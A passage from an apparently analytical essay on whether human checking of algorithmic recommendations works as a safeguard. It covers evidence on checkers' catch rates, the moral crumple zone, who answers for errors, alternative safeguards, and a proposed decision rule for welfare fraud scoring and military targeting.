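Much of the evidence supports Green's claim that people check poorly. The passport officers did no better than untrained people, and participants in the Washington hiring experiment copied moderate bias from the AI almost exactly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. This difference between judges is a stronger reason to test each checker than to give up on checking.

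The two child-welfare studies count against the claim. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny hotline staff overrode many errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated the highest-risk calls about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the gains were concentrated in the more complex referrals. The social workers in that trial had extra information and discussed cases as a group, which a caseworker clearing a queue alone cannot do unless the agency provides for it. Although the trial weakens the premise of Green's proposal, it supports the proposal itself because it is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

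Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Green wants reliable protection, while Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Staff who catch 43% of wrong alerts fail Green's test but may pass Gaube and colleagues' test. Those catches are a clear gain if the agency would run the system even without a checker. But if it would have refused to, the promise of checking helped to cause the harm from the 57% of wrong alerts that staff miss.

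It is unknown how often oversight policies legitimise bad systems. Green's evidence that they do consists of individual cases and does not compare governments that have such policies with governments that don't. Robodebt shows that a government can adopt a harmful system while cutting human review, so governments do not always need an oversight policy to justify a bad system.

### What defenders say a person adds

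Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share some of Green's doubts. They warn against inserting a person simply because an algorithm has a weakness, and want policymakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system. But they list several jobs a person might do in that system, only one of which is correcting errors.

One argument for human checking is that people have information the system lacks. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, reports that a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. A participant said the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. This is one second-hand story, but it fits the hotline evidence, since the social worker could compare the summary with the original.

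Human checking can also be defended on grounds of dignity. In an article on EU law, also called *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that a person can respond to circumstances that a fixed standard ignores. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student and discovers an undiagnosed learning disability. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, adds that whoever dispenses justice should also be subject to the law they apply, which software can't be. Neither argument depends on how many errors the checker catches, but both require someone to listen to the claimant, which a caseworker reading a score in a back office does not do.

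Defenders also say people can limit failures that nobody planned for. Staff partly made up for the hotline fault, which was one such failure. But at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators with misleading readings shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident worse. A person can help in these cases only if they have better information than the system, or at least different information.

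### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for it despite having had little control. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and chose it. Early press reports blamed human error for the accident at Three Mile Island, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored problems with the filters.

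In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators then reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was disabled. The driver had been looking down and may have deserved some of the blame.

Elish does not think people blame the operator after every accident. They are more likely to do so straight after a highly publicised one. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, newspapers blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

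Suppose the fraud-scoring system flags a claim because it has counted the wages of someone else with the same name. The caseworker accepts the flag, the agency suspends the payment, and the claimant loses their home. The log names the caseworker but does not show that the screen left out the date of birth, or that the agency allowed nine minutes for a 20-minute check. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends logs that record what the operator could see when approving a decision. An inquiry could then tell whether the caseworker was careless or could not have caught the error.

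The staff officer at the brigade headquarters is in a similar position. The officer passes four suspected rocket launchers to the artillery as targets, and one turns out to be a water tanker. The software displayed the label "launcher" but not the age of the radio intercept it was based on. The commander approved the strike because the officer had checked the list, and the officer had relied on the label. Investigators who start by asking who selected the target will probably look no further than the officer.

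Recommendations can also shield people from blame. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and suggests that judges felt less exposed to blame if a release went wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which being accountable to others reduced automation bias. An agency should therefore hold checkers responsible for work they could do. Green similarly argues that operators should not be immune from responsibility, but should not answer for a task that nobody could reasonably expect them to perform.

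### Who answers for what

Blame, discipline and legal liability are different, and Elish writes mainly about blame. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the AI Act assigns duties to suppliers and users but does not directly regulate liability. Other laws and contracts therefore largely determine who pays compensation. A claimant would usually sue the agency, while the caseworker risks discipline. The table sets out a proposed division of responsibility that an organisation can adopt before anything goes wrong.

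| Who | What they should answer for | What reduces their responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Skipping a step they had the time, records and authority to do | An impossible workload, missing records, a fault the screen hid |
| Approving authority | Acting without knowing what the check covered, or beyond their powers | Someone concealed a known fault from them |
| Agency or armed force | Choosing the system, staffing the check, testing it and acting on warnings | The supplier misdescribed the system |
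| Supplier | Defects, undisclosed limits and false claims of accuracy | The customer used the system outside agreed limits |

Suppliers may try to avoid their share of responsibility. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes AI providers who disclaim responsibility for harm their systems contribute to, so that a nurse takes the blame for missing a chatbot's dangerous advice on medicines. An agency should settle in the contract who pays for a fault that its staff could not have seen.

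Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions require commanders to prevent and repress breaches of the law of war by their subordinates. Commanders can be responsible if they knew of a breach, or had information from which they should have known, and did not take feasible steps to stop it. A mistaken target does not by itself make a commander a criminal. A commander who personally approves a strike is also directly responsible for that decision, which is usually judged by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available.

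An essay on The Cove argues that published Australian doctrine has not yet explained how this test applies to an AI-derived target. It suggests that a legal officer ask whether evidence "independent of the AI" shows the target is lawful. It also proposes a second authority for strikes above a set level of risk, and a review afterwards that names the model and the evidence used to verify the target.

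*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests random audits to find officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them. A manager or commander who has seen records of approvals that fast can no longer claim to have believed that the officials were really checking.

### What other safeguards do better

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple formula for the errors that get past a check:

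Undetected errors = recommendations × share that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

If a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 recommendations, Caseworker A, who catches 70% of errors, misses 60. If the supplier halves the system's error rate, only 30 get through. To get the same result from checking alone, the agency would have to raise the catch rate to 85%. Managers may not realise they have this choice, because they see the 140 errors the caseworker caught but not the other 60.

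| Safeguard | What it does better than a checker | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | Removes all of its errors | The errors people make unaided, and the loss of any benefit |
| Fixing the system | Removes a repeated fault from every case at once | Faults nobody has found |
| Limiting its use | Makes each error less harmful | Errors within the permitted use |
| Auditing many cases | Finds bias and other patterns | Harm done before the audit |
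| Appeal by the person affected | Brings in facts only that person knows, and gives them a hearing | People who don't appeal, and harm that can't wait |

None of these replaces the check on a single case, but they can make the checker's job much smaller. For example, if an agency uses its fraud score only to open inquiries, a missed error does not by itself stop anyone's payment. Appeals are a poor substitute for this kind of limit, and the people hit by a military strike may not survive to appeal. Green notes that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and that the harm has already begun by the time they do.

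### A decision rule

An organisation should give a human check no credit as a safeguard until it has shown four things:

1. **Error cost.** It has written down what a wrong action does to the person affected and how many wrong actions it will accept. It has also set a limit for sound recommendations that checkers wrongly stop.
2. **Reversibility.** It can name who would undo a wrong action, and how quickly. The EDPS (2026) calls for more robust, fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.
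3. **Available time.** Its checkers have time for a full check of every recommendation, even on the busiest day.
4. **Measured catch rate.** Its own checkers have caught enough seeded errors, with this system and under normal working conditions. The figure to use is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

Until then, the organisation should run the system only if it would be willing to run it with nobody checking. It can still add a checker, who may catch some errors.

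A shortage of time quickly reduces the share of errors a checker catches. If a caseworker catches 70% of the errors in the flags they check, but has time to check only 18 of 40 and the rest go through unchecked, they catch about 32% of all errors.

The share of errors that checkers must catch depends on what the agency does in response to a flag. A modest test can show that checkers meet the 60% minimum the agency set for unnecessary inquiries. If the agency accepts only 10 wrongly suspended payments per 10,000 flags, its checkers must catch 95% of the 200 errors. For the lower end of the interval to reach 95%, they would have to catch more than 70 seeded errors in a row. Few agencies are likely to pass such a test, so it is more realistic to respond to a flag by opening an inquiry, and to suspend the payment only on evidence from the employer or the claimant.

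The rule covers recommendations that a person sees one at a time. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that findings about such reviews do not apply to AI agents that act across several systems without a review of each step. An agency that uses agents has to test whether people can stop them at the points where harm could occur, because a good catch rate on fraud flags does not show that they can.

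For a planned strike, the headquarters can meet the time condition and measure its catch rate in exercises. Because a strike cannot be undone, the headquarters should still have evidence from outside the software, even if the catch rate is high. Without a measured rate, each target on the list is only a lead. An air-defence crew with a minute to decide will often fail the time condition. Its commander then has to rely on limits set beforehand, a separate means of identifying aircraft, and realistic testing. The commander should not count the operator's approval as a further safeguard.
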